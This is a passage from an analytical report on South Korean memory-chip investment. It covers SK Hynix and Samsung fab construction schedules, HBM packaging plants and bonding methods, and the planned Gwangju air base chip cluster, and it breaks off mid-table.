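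Y2 will have about 1.13 million square metres of floor space. SK Hynix plans to start building in July 2027, open the first cleanroom in June 2029 and spend the approved 35.2 trillion won in stages until October 2031. Some of the money is for facilities that the whole site will share, including a research centre, water treatment, utility tunnels and substations, according to the newspaper Hankyung, cited in TrendForce's *Memory Giants Race Ahead* (2026). The first phase of the power and water supply that Y2 needs was 99% complete in August, so the start date depends little on what others have yet to build.

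Y3 and Y4 have no approval, start date or published product, only the 2033 target for the whole site. SK Hynix could meet that target, but its board would have to act fairly soon. The company has allowed a little over four years between the start of work on Y2 and the last of the approved spending. On the same schedule, Y4 would have to break ground by autumn 2029 to be complete at the end of 2033. The board approved Y2 eleven months before its planned start, so a similar lead would put the decision on Y4 in late 2028.

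### Why the new fabs have three floors of cleanrooms

Samsung's P1 to P4 at Pyeongtaek are "double fabs", with cleanrooms on two floors. P5 and all the new fabs at SK Hynix's Yongin site are planned as "triple fabs", with cleanrooms on three floors. A double fab such as P4 has two cleanrooms on each floor, or four in all. A third floor raises the total to six, 50% more on much the same land.

A third floor also creates engineering problems. The Asia Business Daily, which visited P5 in February, explained that tiny vibrations can spoil a chip, so builders have to control the shaking from thousands of machines on three levels. Carriers move wafers between machines along tracks under the ceiling, and in a triple fab those routes also have to run between floors. To save time, Samsung's construction affiliate, Samsung C&T, has suppliers assemble blocks of gas piping and wiring elsewhere, then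 fits them together on site.

The change is partly due to a looser legal limit on floor area ratio, which is the total floor space of a site's buildings divided by its land area. In 2025 the South Korean government let industrial sites with companies in strategic technologies go up to 1.4 times the usual maximum. SK Hynix used this to enlarge the cleanrooms at the three-floor Y1, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Another 21.6 Trillion Won Poured In*. Samsung applied in the summer of 2026 to raise the limit at Pyeongtaek by the same factor, from 350% to 490%, according to TrendForce's *Samsung to Break Ground on KRW 6T Onyang HBM Fab in Sept* (2026).

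Samsung's three-floor design for Pyeongtaek was public by February, and the frame of P5 was already going up in July. In August the company was still waiting for permission to change the limit, but it was evidently confident of getting it.

A triple fab's wafer output depends on how many of its six cleanrooms the owner fills, so it won't necessarily be 50% higher than a double fab's. The amount of memory it produces also depends on what the owner makes there. HBM needs so many more wafers per bit that a triple fab making only HBM could produce fewer bits than a double fab making none.

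### Pyeongtaek and Hwaseong

Samsung can add capacity soonest in buildings it already has. At P4, it is installing a line for 1c DRAM, which has finer circuits than the previous generation, 1b. Samsung uses 1c dies in its newest HBM. At Hwaseong, it is using empty cleanroom space in its H1 complex to expand what TrendForce calls "end-fab" capacity for ordinary DRAM, which seems to mean the last stages of work on the wafer. Samsung has not published the investment or wafer capacity for either project, so their size is hard to judge.

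Construction of P5 began in 2022 but later stalled, with rumours of a suspension and arguments over the design. The tower cranes stood idle until November 2025. That month Samsung's management committee decided to go ahead with the frame, aiming to start operations in 2028, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Samsung Unveils 450 Trillion Won Investment Blueprint*. The rise in memory prices revived the project, which had approval seven months before the June briefing.

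Samsung did not announce a budget for P5, but The Asia Business Daily reported an industry estimate of more than 60 trillion won. Hornbeck (2026), in *Samsung speeds up construction of P5 cleanroom for HBM production*, gave a range of $23 billion to $46 billion for a fab of this kind, or about 33 to 66 trillion won at the time. Samsung has also not settled what it will make there. HBM is the most likely product, but reports also mention ordinary DRAM, NAND and processors for other companies. Because the fab has separate floors, Samsung can put off part of the decision.

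Reports from summer 2026 disagree about how far construction had progressed at P5, Samsung's fifth Pyeongtaek fab. In mid-July, 권 (2026) reported in *삼성 평택 5공장, 10조+α 반도체 장비 발주 임박* that the frame was going up. On 7 August, TrendForce cited a report in Sisa Journal, a Korean magazine, that the exterior was complete. Two weeks later, TrendForce cited a newspaper report of "foundation work" on both P5 buildings. The foundation work was probably mostly for Fab 2, and the report of a complete exterior was probably premature.

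Contracts are better evidence, because the suppliers publish them and each kind of work has its place in the sequence. 박 lists several for P5:

| Month in 2026 | Contract | Billion won |
|---|---|---|
| July | Cleanroom products | 15.6 |
| September | General piping | 148.1 |
| October | Electrical work in Fab 1 | About 53 |
| December | Equipment that probably supplies chemicals to the machines | 96.5 |
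| December | Underground power conduit outside the site | 111 |

In February, Samsung was aiming to start the cleanrooms early in the third quarter and the piping by the end of the year, according to Hornbeck. The July and September contracts fit that schedule. Chemical supply usually comes shortly before the main process machines, and its contract ends on 5 April 2027. The five contracts are evidence of the stage Fab 1 has reached, but they total less than 1% of the 60 trillion won estimate, so they are very weak evidence of how much Samsung will spend.

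Samsung's orders for the main machines are expected later than the press first suggested. In July, 권 reported that Samsung had almost finished choosing suppliers for the first line and that orders worth over 10 trillion won were imminent. In December, 박 expected those orders to begin in earnest in April or May 2027. Samsung has discussed taking delivery in May or June, two months sooner than it previously planned. The nine-month gap doesn't necessarily mean the orders are in trouble, since choosing a supplier and signing an order are separate steps, but it is a reason to be cautious about future reports that orders are imminent.

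P5 Fab 2 will be identical to Fab 1, so Samsung won't need a second round of design and checking. In May, The Asia Business Daily's *SK hynix to Begin Construction of Phase 2 of Yongin Fab 1* reported that Samsung had moved Fab 2's ground-breaking from early 2027 to the second half of 2026. According to Sisa Journal, as relayed by TrendForce, Samsung originally planned to build the two fabs one after the other but changed its plan at the government's request. If so, the government pressed for speed both before and at the June briefing.

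Sisa Journal also expects the two P5 fabs to match the capacity of P1 to P4. Two triple fabs would have twelve cleanrooms and four double fabs have sixteen, so each P5 cleanroom would have to produce about a third more than the older ones. Larger rooms and newer machines could make up the difference, but Samsung hasn't published figures that show whether they will.

### Samsung's six fabs at Yongin

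Samsung has not started building a fab at the national industrial complex in Yongin. The state developer, Korea Land & Housing Corporation (LH), has to clear and level the land first. A group led by the builder Daewoo E&C won the first contract with a bid of 868.6 billion won, according to *Yongin national chip cluster construction begins this month amid compensation, fast-track risks* (Ko, 2026). The contract covers 3.45 of the site's 7.78 square kilometres, including the plot for the first fab. LH planned to start work in October and have the plot ready for Samsung to begin building in 2028.

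Samsung has also brought forward its first Yongin fab. In July, The Korea Times' *Samsung Electronics to bring forward opening of 1st Yongin chip plant* (2026) cited industry sources as saying the fab would start operating in 2029. 박 (2026) reported in *용인 과학축제에 펼쳐진 '반도체 도시'…삼성전자 팹 2029년 가동* that by October the target was October 2029, about a year earlier than before. The date for all six fabs has moved from 2047 to 2040.

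October 2029 is a very demanding target. Even if Samsung starts on 1 January 2028, it will have 21 months. SK Hynix expects to need at least 32 months from groundwork to first production wafers at Y1, and TrendForce reported in August that a new fab usually takes more than three years. Twenty-one months is about enough to open a first cleanroom, if everything goes well. Either Samsung means opening a first cleanroom when it says "operation", or meeting the date would require a faster pace than either company has planned for anywhere else.

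Land acquisition could cause delay. The Korea Federation for Environmental Movement, an activist group, claimed in September that more than half of the landowners had refused the compensation on offer. LH disputed this, saying procedures were complete or in the settlement stage for 99% of the private land. But Ko also quotes an LH manager as saying that 43% had agreed to its proposals and the rest had rejected them and asked for a ruling on a higher payment, which matches the activists' claim. The 99% figure measures progress on the paperwork. Since the owners who refused are already in the process that ends in compulsory purchase, they may be able to raise the price and delay the project, but they probably can't stop it.

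Archaeologists are also surveying 27 places on the site. Residents object to new transmission towers and to the water plans. The designs include three gas-fired power units, and Samsung hopes to reuse 450,000 tonnes of treated sewage water a day from three nearby cities.

The reported cost of the complex, about 360 trillion won, is out of date. 박 still used that figure in October, but The Asia Business Daily had already reported it in February, before the June plan. Samsung's June disclosure has no newer figure for the complex because it combines the complex with the company's existing chip sites.

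### Building the shell first

Both companies now construct buildings well before they know how many machines they will want to install. Hornbeck calls Samsung's approach "Shell First," in which the company completes the building and its cleanrooms but holds back most of the equipment budget until demand is clear. Samsung said on its October earnings call that it would secure cleanrooms early and add machines as the market required.

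SK Hynix describes a similar practice, but it could also pause between cleanrooms. Its finance chief, Kim Woo-hyun, said in October that the company would build the frames of its new fabs, including those at Yongin and M17, earlier than planned but open their cleanrooms in stages (정 and 황, 2026, *SK하닉 "신규 팹 건설 일정 앞당겨…클린룸, 단계별 오픈*). It would then adjust equipment and production growth to demand. A fab with a finished frame and only two of its six cleanrooms open could therefore still be on plan.

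A company that already has an empty cleanroom can respond to new orders within about a year, or somewhat longer if the machine makers have a backlog. SK Hynix expects to need less than a year to get production wafers out of Y1 once the cleanroom is ready and the machines are available. A shell takes about two years to reach its first cleanroom, so a company that waits for orders before starting construction will be almost three years late, and memory prices may have fallen by then.

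An empty shell is expensive but costs much less than a full fab. The 31 trillion won for Y1's shell and cleanrooms is about a fifth of the 150 trillion won that SK Hynix has pledged, on average, for each Yongin fab. If demand collapsed just after construction finished, the company could still avoid most of the cost of a full fab.

This makes new buildings a poor measure of new memory supply. According to *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会* (董, 2026), SK Hynix's managers said on the October call that more investment and more fabs do not bring an equal increase in supply, because HBM takes more resources to make and finer circuits no longer add bits as quickly as they did. The managers were answering a question about a possible glut and had good reason to sound reassuring, but the wafer figures for HBM support their claim that it takes more resources to make.

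Builders may be harder to find than money. The Asia Business Daily put the daily workforce at P5 at 15,000 to 20,000 in February, and Y1 had about 20,000 workers in November. 박 reported in December that Samsung C&T had begun leaving offices and other ordinary buildings to different contractors so it could concentrate on fabs. SK Hynix wants to start M17 and Y2 in 2027, while work continues on P5 and the second half of Y1. Samsung's first Yongin fab is due to follow in 2028. These schedules depend on having enough skilled workers for all the projects.

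### Approved money against pledged money

SK Hynix's board has approved 31 trillion won for the Y1 fab and 35.2 trillion won for Y2. The total of 66.2 trillion won is 11% of the 600 trillion won the company has pledged at Yongin. That share is low for two ordinary reasons, though it can look like a weak commitment.

The 66.2 trillion won approved so far is well below the pledge for two reasons. First, the board has approved only two of the four fabs. At an average of 150 trillion won each, those two account for 300 trillion of the pledge, and 66.2 trillion is 22% of that. Second, approvals pay mainly for shells and cleanrooms. SK Hynix has said this about Y1, and the size of the Y2 approval suggests the same. At 35.2 trillion won, it is under a quarter of the average cost of a Yongin fab, even though it includes a research centre and other shared facilities. Y2 and M17 also cost about the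 same per square metre, roughly 31 million and 28 million won, which suggests that their approvals cover similar things.

SK Hynix's other fabs give similar results.

| Project | Approved, trillion won | Pledged or expected, trillion won | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| M15X | 5.3 | More than 20 | At most 27% |
| M17 | 19.1 | 80 | 24% |
| Y1 and Y2, against half the Yongin pledge | 66.2 | 300 | 22% |
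| All of Yongin | 66.2 | 600 | 11% |

M15X is the most useful comparison because SK Hynix has finished it. The board first approved about a quarter of the eventual cost, and the company later filled the fab with machines. This shows that a fab can be built and used even if the board initially approves only a small share of its cost. But one case doesn't prove that the others will go the same way, particularly since SK Hynix was filling M15X during the strongest memory market on record.

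Approved spending will also remain a small share of SK Hynix's 600 trillion won pledge for a long time, even if everything goes to plan. If the board approves Y3 and Y4 at the same price as Y2, the total for Yongin would rise to about 137 trillion won, or 23% of the pledge. Nearly all the rest would go to machines, which the company buys for one production line at a time over many years. A higher share could be bad news if it came from SK Hynix cutting the pledge.

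Samsung approved the frame of P5 without publishing a sum, so the approved share of its planned 1,650 trillion won, which covers several sites over fifteen years, can't be calculated. The 60 trillion won estimate for P5 would be under 4% of that total, but it is an industry guess rather than an approved sum.

Missed steps are a better warning than a low percentage. At Y1, the steps to watch in 2027 are machine installation soon after the first cleanroom opens in February and wafer output by the end of the year. At P5, the step to watch is the arrival of orders, now expected in April or May. A delay of a few months in either case would be normal, but an open cleanroom with nothing on order would mean that the company had started to hold back, as it is free to do.

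If SK Hynix's board hasn't approved Y3 and Y4 by about late 2028, completion in 2033 will be hard to believe, even if the company keeps that target. A new disclosure that pushed back the end date for Y2 or M17 would be an earlier sign that the 2033 date is in doubt.

Any change to these dates should show up first in spending plans. In October SK Hynix said that its capital spending would rise markedly in 2027, partly to get Y1 into production, and that long-term contracts, backed by deposits and other guarantees, covered more than half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028. A cut to its spending forecast while those contracts still stood would be more worrying than a pause in construction, because it would suggest that the company no longer expected customers to buy what they had agreed to. Construction can resume after a pause, as it did at P5, where work stopped until prices recovered and Samsung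 then doubled the project.

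## HBM packaging lines in the Chungcheong region

DRAM wafers from fabs such as M15X and P4 become HBM only at a packaging plant, so a shortage of packaging lines can limit HBM output even when there are spare wafers. Samsung and SK Hynix are each building a packaging plant in the Chungcheong region, and SK Hynix is building another in Indiana.

### From wafer to stack

SK Hynix described its process in August 2026 at Hot Chips, a chip-design conference held at Stanford. ServeTheHome's *SK hynix HBM Packaging at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) has notes from the talk, and the main steps are these:

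1. Machines etch narrow holes into the silicon of the DRAM wafer and fill them with copper to make the through-silicon vias. SK Hynix puts their number at more than 20,000 for HBM4.
2. After adding the metal wiring, the maker grinds the wafer from the back. A new wafer is about 775 micrometres thick. For sixteen-layer HBM4, SK Hynix grinds it down to 30 micrometres, according to TrendForce, which is about a third of the thickness of a sheet of paper.
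3. The maker adds contacts to the back of the wafer, cuts it into dies and tests them. Microscopic solder bumps will connect each die to the next.
4. A machine stacks the good dies on the logic die, also called the base die, and a bonding step joins them. SK Hynix has twelve-layer HBM4 in production, and its sixteen-layer version is still going through qualification.
5. SK Hynix tests each finished stack. One that passes is a "known good stacked die".
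6. Whoever assembles the AI processor sets it beside the stacks on an interposer, a slice of silicon with very fine wiring that connects them.

The test in step 5 matters because a Blackwell or Rubin processor has eight stacks around it, and one bad stack can spoil the seven good ones and an expensive processor. SK Hynix also pointed out that memory used to go into a computer last. HBM now goes in early, so the stacks have to survive the heat and stress of the rest of the assembly.

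The sixth step mostly happens outside South Korea. The Taiwanese company TSMC does it for Nvidia, using a method called CoWoS. According to *삼성전자, 온양서 '패키징 승부수'…HBM·파운드리 동시 강화* (박, 2026), Samsung has its own version and hopes to sell customers the processor, the HBM and the assembly as a single order, but TSMC is ahead. The new Chungcheong plants are mainly for the earlier steps.

### Joining the layers

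A sixteen-layer stack has to fit within 775 micrometres, the thickness of one wafer before grinding. Sixteen dies, each 30 micrometres thick, take up 480 micrometres, leaving less than 300 for the base die, the gaps between layers and everything else. Dies this thin bend easily, and Samsung and SK Hynix use different methods to join them.

Samsung and Micron use thermal compression with a non-conductive film (TC-NCF), according to an older TrendForce article. For each layer, a machine lays a film between two dies, then applies heat and pressure so that the film melts and glues them together.

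SK Hynix used the same method until 2019, when it switched to mass reflow with moulded underfill (MR-MUF). It stacks all the dies and then heats the stack, melting all the bumps at once. A liquid epoxy then fills the gaps and hardens. This takes fewer steps, and SK Hynix says the epoxy also carries heat away better than the film does. The company reported 36% better heat dissipation for its first product made this way than for the previous generation, but these are different products, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the bonding method.

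MR-MUF became harder to use in 2023, when SK Hynix went from eight layers to twelve and had to make each die 40% thinner, which made warping a serious problem. The company responded by briefly applying intense heat to each die as the machine sets it down, which tacks it in place before the main heating. This brings back some of the layer-by-layer work that MR-MUF had avoided.

(The ServeTheHome notes have the heat comparison the other way round, with TC-NCF as the cooler method. The writers were taking notes live and asked readers to excuse errors, and SK Hynix has published the opposite, so they probably swapped the two.)

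Hybrid bonding, the expected successor to both methods, uses no bumps. The maker polishes the two surfaces until they are almost perfectly flat, presses them together at room temperature and heats them to more than 200°C. Silicon dioxide on one die bonds to silicon dioxide on the other, and copper bonds to copper. With no gap to fill, the maker can fit more layers into the same height or use thicker dies, and can put connections closer together. DIGITIMES reported in March that Samsung has also claimed over 20% less thermal resistance than with thermal compression.

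Hybrid bonding is difficult to do in volume. Chiang (2026), in *HBM hybrid bonding delayed by 300°C heat and CMP dishing*, reported that process control and cost could delay it beyond HBM5, the generation in which the industry had expected it. Dishing occurs when polishing wears the soft copper pads down further than the material around them, so that two facing pads may not meet. Samsung and SK Hynix are also under less pressure to switch than before. According to TechNews' *JEDEC 放寬 HBM 厚度規範，傳三星、SK 海力士延後導入混合鍵合技術* (2026), JEDEC, which sets memory standards, has relaxed its stack height limit, and both companies may leave hybrid bonding out of HBM4 as a result.

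SK Hynix plans to keep MR-MUF through sixteen-layer HBM4E but thinks it will have to change methods above twenty layers. TechNews' *三星混合鍵合 HBM 延至 2029 年，瞄準輝達 Feynman 平台一次亮相* (2026) reported industry talk that Samsung's mass production with hybrid bonding may slip to 2029 or 2030. If so, Samsung will open its new Onyang plant a year or two before it needs hybrid bonding machines in quantity, which is a good technical reason not to fill the building at once.

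### How small losses compound

If each layer had a 99% chance of success, for example, about 89% of twelve-layer stacks would work, because 0.99 to the twelfth power is about 0.89.

| Chance that one layer bonds correctly | 8 layers | 12 layers | 16 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 85% | 78% | 72% |
| 99% | 92% | 89% | 85% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 99% | 98% |

This calculation is simplified because it treats each layer's success as independent of the others, which is doubtful for MR-MUF, where a single heating step joins every layer. But it shows how much a packaging plant can affect memory supply. Raising the success rate per layer from 99% to 99.9% would give about 11% more working twelve-layer stacks from the same wafers.

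Shorter stacks also waste fewer dies. Wang (2026), in *Samsung, SK Hynix eye 2Q27 shipments of 8-layer HBM4 to Nvidia*, reported that the two companies aim to start volume shipments of eight-layer HBM4 in the second quarter of 2027, while Nvidia reconsiders the memory for its Rubin Ultra processors. At a 99% yield per layer, eight-layer stacks would provide about 4% more working memory than twelve-layer ones from the same number of dies. That is a small gain, and Wang does not suggest it is the reason for the change.

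### Cheonan and Onyang

The three plants under construction differ a good deal in size and cost.

| Plant | Planned cost | Work began | Cleanroom space | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Onyang Line 5 (Samsung) | 6 trillion won for the building, 40 trillion for machines | September 2026 | 31,000 square metres | Operation in June 2028 |
| P&T7, Cheongju (SK Hynix) | 19 to 20 trillion won | April 2026 | 150,000 square metres, including 90,000 for testing wafers | Completion by the end of 2027 |
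| West Lafayette, Indiana (SK Hynix) | More than $4 billion, or about 5.5 trillion won | April 2026 | Not stated | Mass production in the third quarter of 2029 |

Samsung has two packaging sites in South Chungcheong. It does its advanced packaging, including HBM, at Cheonan. At Onyang, in the neighbouring city of Asan, it has assembled and tested ordinary memory for 35 years, largely on older lines, according to 이 (2026), in *[메가 프로젝트 첫 삽]'범용 조립'서 'AI 메모리 심장'으로…온양에 모인 삼성의 카드*. With Line 5, Samsung will also stack, bond and inspect HBM at Onyang, and it intends to run the two sites as one packaging base.

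Samsung broke ground on Line 5 on 12 November 2026, with President Lee attending. The building will add about 150,000 square metres of floor space to the campus. The cleanroom will take up about a fifth of that space, across three floors. Samsung expects to create around 700 jobs there, while 3,400 people will work on the construction site on an average day.

The company has published less about Cheonan. In July it pledged 56 trillion won for its Chungcheong sites, according to Yonhap's *Samsung, SK hynix to build HBM packaging fabs in Chungcheong region* (2026), and by November the figure was 60 trillion. Onyang accounted for 46 trillion of each total. The remainder, which grew from 10 trillion to 14 trillion won, is presumably mostly for Cheonan.

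The 40 trillion won for machines at Onyang looks too large for Line 5 alone. Building and machines together come to almost 1.5 billion won per square metre of cleanroom, compared with about 130 million at P&T7. More than half of P&T7's cleanroom is for testing wafers, but that difference can hardly explain a gap of more than ten times. The 6 trillion won for the building fits Line 5, at about 40 million won per square metre of new floor, not far above what SK Hynix has approved for Y2 and M17. The 40 trillion therefore probably includes machines for later lines at Onyang, or several rounds of replacement. Lee reported that the money is for new HBM "lines", in the plural.

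### Where the saved year came from

Samsung now plans to start operating Line 5 in June 2028, which it says is a year ahead of its original schedule. The president and the press gave much of the credit to faster permits.

정 (2026) reports in *삼성 113조 아산 투자 첫발…온양에 HBM 패키징 5라인* that the city of Asan formed a task force on 13 July under the deputy mayor, with staff from 29 departments. A company enlarging a factory needs approval for the change and a building permit. The city processed the two in parallel and granted both on 26 August. By the city's account, the procedures took three months rather than the usual ten.

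But most of the time saved since July has to come from building and equipping the plant faster, not from faster permits. Late that month, Wang (2026) reported in *Samsung to break ground on Onyang HBM expansion in October* that Samsung planned to start building in October 2026 and begin mass production in May 2029, 31 months later. Samsung started in September, only a month sooner, but the time from the start of building to mass production has fallen from 31 months to 21. The July plan may already have allowed for quick permits, however, since the task force was at work by then.

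Different wording may account for some of the year Samsung says it has gained. The July target was for mass production, while the November one is for "operation". At its Indiana plant, SK Hynix has allowed nine to eleven months between finishing the cleanroom and starting mass production. If Samsung meant only that it would open the cleanroom in June 2028, a similar interval would put mass production in the spring of 2029, close to the original target. The gain is probably real, since Samsung presumably compared the same milestone in both schedules, but the company hasn't given a new date for mass production.

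Twenty-one months is at least a realistic time for the building. SK Hynix has allowed about 20 months for P&T7, which is bigger.

### P&T7 in Cheongju

SK Hynix announced its decision to build P&T7, its seventh "package and test" plant, on 13 January 2026 and broke ground on 22 April, before the June plan. The industry ministry still included the investment in the Chungcheong pledges of 2 July, so those pledges were not all new.

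According to *SK hynix Breaks Ground on Cheongju Advanced Packaging Plant* (The Financial News, 2026), three floors of the plant, with 60,000 square metres of cleanroom, will be used for wafer-level packaging, which means packaging and testing a whole wafer before cutting it up. Another seven floors, with 90,000 square metres, will be used for testing wafers. In April, the company planned to complete the testing lines in October 2027 and the packaging lines by February 2028. In July, chief executive Kwak Noh-jung gave the end of 2027 as the completion date for the whole plant (Song, *SK hynix's Kwak No-jeong*, 2026).

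P&T7 will mainly turn DRAM from the nearby M15X fab into HBM. The Asia Business Daily's *SK hynix to Build 19 Trillion Won Advanced Packaging Fab in Cheongju* quotes the company as saying that being close to the front-end fab is "extremely important" for logistics and stable operation. SK Hynix also mentioned the government's wish for balanced regional growth. The schedule supports the practical reason, because M15X is nearly full of machines and will be running at full capacity for about a year before P&T7 is complete. Until then, SK Hynix must rely on its existing packaging lines, including those at Icheon and the older P&T3 plant in Cheongju.

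### The Indiana plant

SK Hynix's third packaging base will be in West Lafayette, Indiana, on land owned by Purdue University. The company will make the DRAM wafers in South Korea and ship them there for stacking, packaging and testing. 권 (2026) reported in *SK하이닉스, 美서 HBM 첫 생산…인디애나팹 2029년 가동* that the plant will produce HBM4E, the generation after the one now in production. It will be the first HBM made in the United States, where the government has been pressing chipmakers to build.

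Kwak put the plant's capacity at several hundred thousand DRAM wafers a year, according to The Investor's *SK weighs further US expansion beyond Indiana* (2026). If that means 300,000, it is 25,000 a month, slightly more than the first batch of machines at Y1 will process. The plant will add packaging capacity but no DRAM, so its output will depend on how many wafers SK Hynix can spare from its Korean fabs. Those wafers will have to cross the Pacific, so packaging evidently doesn't have to be done near the fab, though being close is useful at Cheongju.

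The project is running about a year late. When SK Hynix announced it in April 2024, the company planned to start mass production in the second half of 2028, according to Purdue University's *SK hynix announces semiconductor advanced packaging investment in Purdue Research Park*. It now expects to finish the cleanroom in October 2028 and start mass production in the third quarter of 2029. Cai and Yang (2026) reported that the cost has risen only slightly, from $3.87 billion to a little over $4 billion, and that the US government has agreed to contribute up to $458 million in grants and $500 million in loans.

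### What the groundbreaking at Onyang is evidence of

정 describes Line 5 as the first of the government's mega-project investments to go into construction, which is correct if one counts only projects that started after the June briefing. SK Hynix started P&T7, which is in the same region and on the same list of pledges, two months before there was a plan. In October, a few weeks after Line 5 started, two other Samsung companies also began work in the region, on a display line in Asan and a plant in Sejong for the boards that chips sit on.

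Groundbreaking ceremonies don't reliably mark the start of construction. Samsung had been building at Onyang for two months when the president took part in the ceremony there. SK Hynix had been building in Indiana for four months before its August ceremony, and steel columns were already standing.

The foundation work is better evidence because it means Samsung has its permits and is paying builders. That makes the 6 trillion won for the building, 13% of the 46 trillion total, fairly safe. The other 87% is for machines. *이재용 "온양, 최첨단 HBM 거점으로"…공장 가동 1년 앞당긴다* (박, 2026) reports that Samsung will spend the total in sequence. The company gave no yearly schedule at the ceremony, so it can hold back machines here as it does at its fabs.

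Samsung has a commercial reason to buy the first machines on time. In October it said that it had settled its HBM volumes for 2027, that customers were asking for more, and that it expected shortages to last through 2028. But if Line 5 opens in June 2028, it will make most of its HBM after 2028. Later purchases of machines will depend on demand from 2029 onward and on how soon hybrid bonding is ready.

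Orders for bonding and testing machines would be much stronger evidence of a coming production line than the groundbreaking. Samsung will have to place the first orders in 2027 or very early in 2028 to have a working line by June 2028. Suppliers often publish large orders, as several have done for P5, so outsiders should be able to tell in advance whether Samsung will open a production line or a mostly empty building.

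## The Gwangju air base site and its timetable

A week after Samsung and SK Hynix pledged four fabs in the southwest, the government chose Gwangju Air Base as the site. The South Korean air force trains pilots there, and airlines use it for domestic flights. Under the government's timetable, the site would produce its first memory chips in June 2030. The air force still occupies the base, US forces have rights to part of it, and neither chipmaker's board has approved a fab there.

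### How the government chose the base

In early June, the plans for Gwangju looked far smaller. On 11 June, Kang and Ko (2026) reported in *Samsung Electronics semiconductor plant effectively finalized for 150,000 pyeong* that Samsung had almost settled on a plot in Cheomdan 3 District, elsewhere in the city. The 150,000 pyeong is about half a square kilometre, or 6% of the area the government has now set aside.

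On 6 July, President Lee chaired the meeting that picked the air base. Samsung president Kim Yong-kwan and SK Hynix chief executive Kwak Noh-jung attended, according to Financial News' *800 Trillion Won Semiconductor Cluster to Be Built on Gwangju Military Airport* (2026). Afterwards Kang Hoon-sik, the presidential chief of staff, said the companies considered the base the most suitable candidate site in the southwest. The ground is already level, and because the state owns it, there should be few private owners to buy out. The base is also close to central Gwangju and a high-speed railway station, which should help with recruiting staff, according to *Gwangju Airport site chosen for southwestern chip hub* (Lee, 2026).

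That is the presidential office's account of what the companies wanted. *Tight timeline puts southwestern chip cluster plan at risk* (Nam, 2026) cites industry officials as saying that both companies at first preferred to keep expanding at Yongin, where they already have suppliers and where staff would find it easier to move. Both accounts can be true, because the base can be the best site in the southwest without being the companies' first choice in the country.

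On 29 July a land ministry committee named 8.26 million square metres in and around the base as the candidate site for a national industrial complex. According to The Asia Business Daily's *Gwangju Military Airport Site Designated as 2.5 Million Pyeong Semiconductor National Industrial*, the ministry still has to draw up a plan and formally designate the complex before compensation or construction can begin. Earlier that month the ministry had imposed a two-year permit requirement on larger land sales across 364 square kilometres in and around the site, presumably to deter speculators.

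### What the companies would build

Samsung would build two fabs on the southern half of the site and SK Hynix two on the northern half, according to Korean press reports cited in *Chipmakers set to sign agreements for Gwangju facilities amid US tariff pressure* (Nam, 2026). Industry minister Kim Jung-kwan told parliament on 10 November that the companies would settle the fab layout that month (박, 2026, *김정관 "호남 반도체 클러스터 팹 배치, 이달 안에 마무리 예정*). He called the layout the starting point of the project. Planners can't position the substations and waste-water plants until they know where the fabs will stand.

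The site has plenty of room. The government is considering a first phase of two fabs on 2.08 million square metres, a quarter of the total. At that density, four fabs would fill only half the site. Samsung's national complex at Yongin is slightly smaller than the full Gwangju site and has room for six. Even so, 이 reported in September that SK Hynix has told the local government it wants as much land as possible. The land ministry is also considering adding land for suppliers and housing. The companies may be planning unusually large fabs or want to keep space for later ones.

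Samsung and SK Hynix have both pledged memory fabs, but neither has said whether the fabs will make DRAM, NAND or both, which manufacturing generation they will use, or how many wafers they will process. The companies have little reason to decide now. SK Hynix also hasn't named products for its third and fourth fabs at Yongin, which are due by 2033.

### The official schedule

The original idea was to build a new air base in Muan, a coastal county in South Jeolla Province, and then move the air force there. But the new base isn't due until the end of 2032, two and a half years after the first chips are supposed to ship from Gwangju. The government has two ways around this.

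One option is to move the base's functions temporarily to other airfields. On 10 August President Lee told the defence ministry to do this by mid-2028, according to Choi (2026), in *President Lee*. The ministry's candidates are the bases at Yecheon, Seosan and Chungju. *South Korea to launch $3.5 billion chip fund*, a Reuters report by Shim and Kim (2026), gave a slightly later date for the government's plan to finish the dispersal, "by the second half of 2028".

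The other option is to start building on land the air force doesn't use for flying. 장 (2026) reported in *광주 군공항 이전·반도체 산단 병행 추진…2029년 팹 1차 완공* that the chip complex would begin on the ammunition depot land, which the government expects to obtain first. Other Korean reports call this land the "planned relocation site" for the depot. If that means the air force planned to move the depot there but hasn't yet, there may be little to clear.

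| Target | Step | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| December 2026 | Entry agreements with both companies | An agreed layout for the fabs |
| Early 2027 at the earliest | Ground works on the first-phase land | Surveys and design, now under way |
| Second half of 2027 | Designation as a national industrial complex | A finished plan for the complex |
| Mid-2028 | Air force functions moved to other bases | Talks with the US, and facilities at those bases |
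| End of 2028 | First power and water supply | Lines and pipes to the site |
| End of 2029 | Two fabs built | Board approvals, and land ready to build on |
| June 2030 | First mass production | Machines installed and working |
| End of 2032 | New air base at Muan completed | Muan's consent, and construction |

*전남광주시, 삼성 평택 두 번째 방문…전력·용수가 호남 반도체 변수* (권, 2026) gives early 2027 as the earliest date for ground works. But construction is supposed to wait for designation, which vice land minister Kim Yi-tak said in November was possible in the second half of 2027. Either the ground works will be preparatory work that doesn't need designation, or they will start later than planned. Kim Jung-kwan said the government was considering starting work on parts of the site before the air force leaves.

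In mid-November, lorries were removing soil from an apartment building site in Gwangju. The soil will go to the air base as fill to strengthen the ground, which may be level but evidently isn't ready to support a fab.

### The 2029 date

Several news reports in August said the first fab would be completed in 2029. The date comes from Kim Jung-kwan's report to the cabinet on 11 August, but accounts differ on what he said would be complete. The Asia Business Daily's *Kim Jongkwan* says "the first phase of the semiconductor fab". Money Today's *Minister of Trade, Industry and Energy* (2026), a machine translation from Korean, says the first phase of the industrial complex, which could mean only land, roads and utilities.

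The government aims to finish building two fabs by the end of 2029 and begin mass production six months later, according to the November account of its plan. Neither company has published a completion date of its own.

Six months is a short time between completing a fab and starting mass production. At Y1, its first Yongin fab, SK Hynix has allowed eight to ten months between opening the first cleanroom and shipping production wafers. With the same gap, two fabs whose first cleanrooms opened on schedule at the end of 2029 would start production between August and October 2030.

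### How long a fab takes

When President Lee ordered the base cleared, he compared the project with TSMC's fab in Kumamoto, Japan. The Asia Business Daily's *Lee* says that plant took two years and four months. SK Hynix's schedule for Y1 is about 32 months from the start of construction to the first production wafers, and TrendForce says a new fab usually takes more than three years. The table applies each of these three durations to Gwangju.

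| Pace | Latest start that meets the official target | Result of starting in July 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Kumamoto, 28 months to a finished plant | August 2027 | Plant finished in November 2030 |
| Y1, 32 months to production wafers | October 2027 | Wafers in March 2031 |
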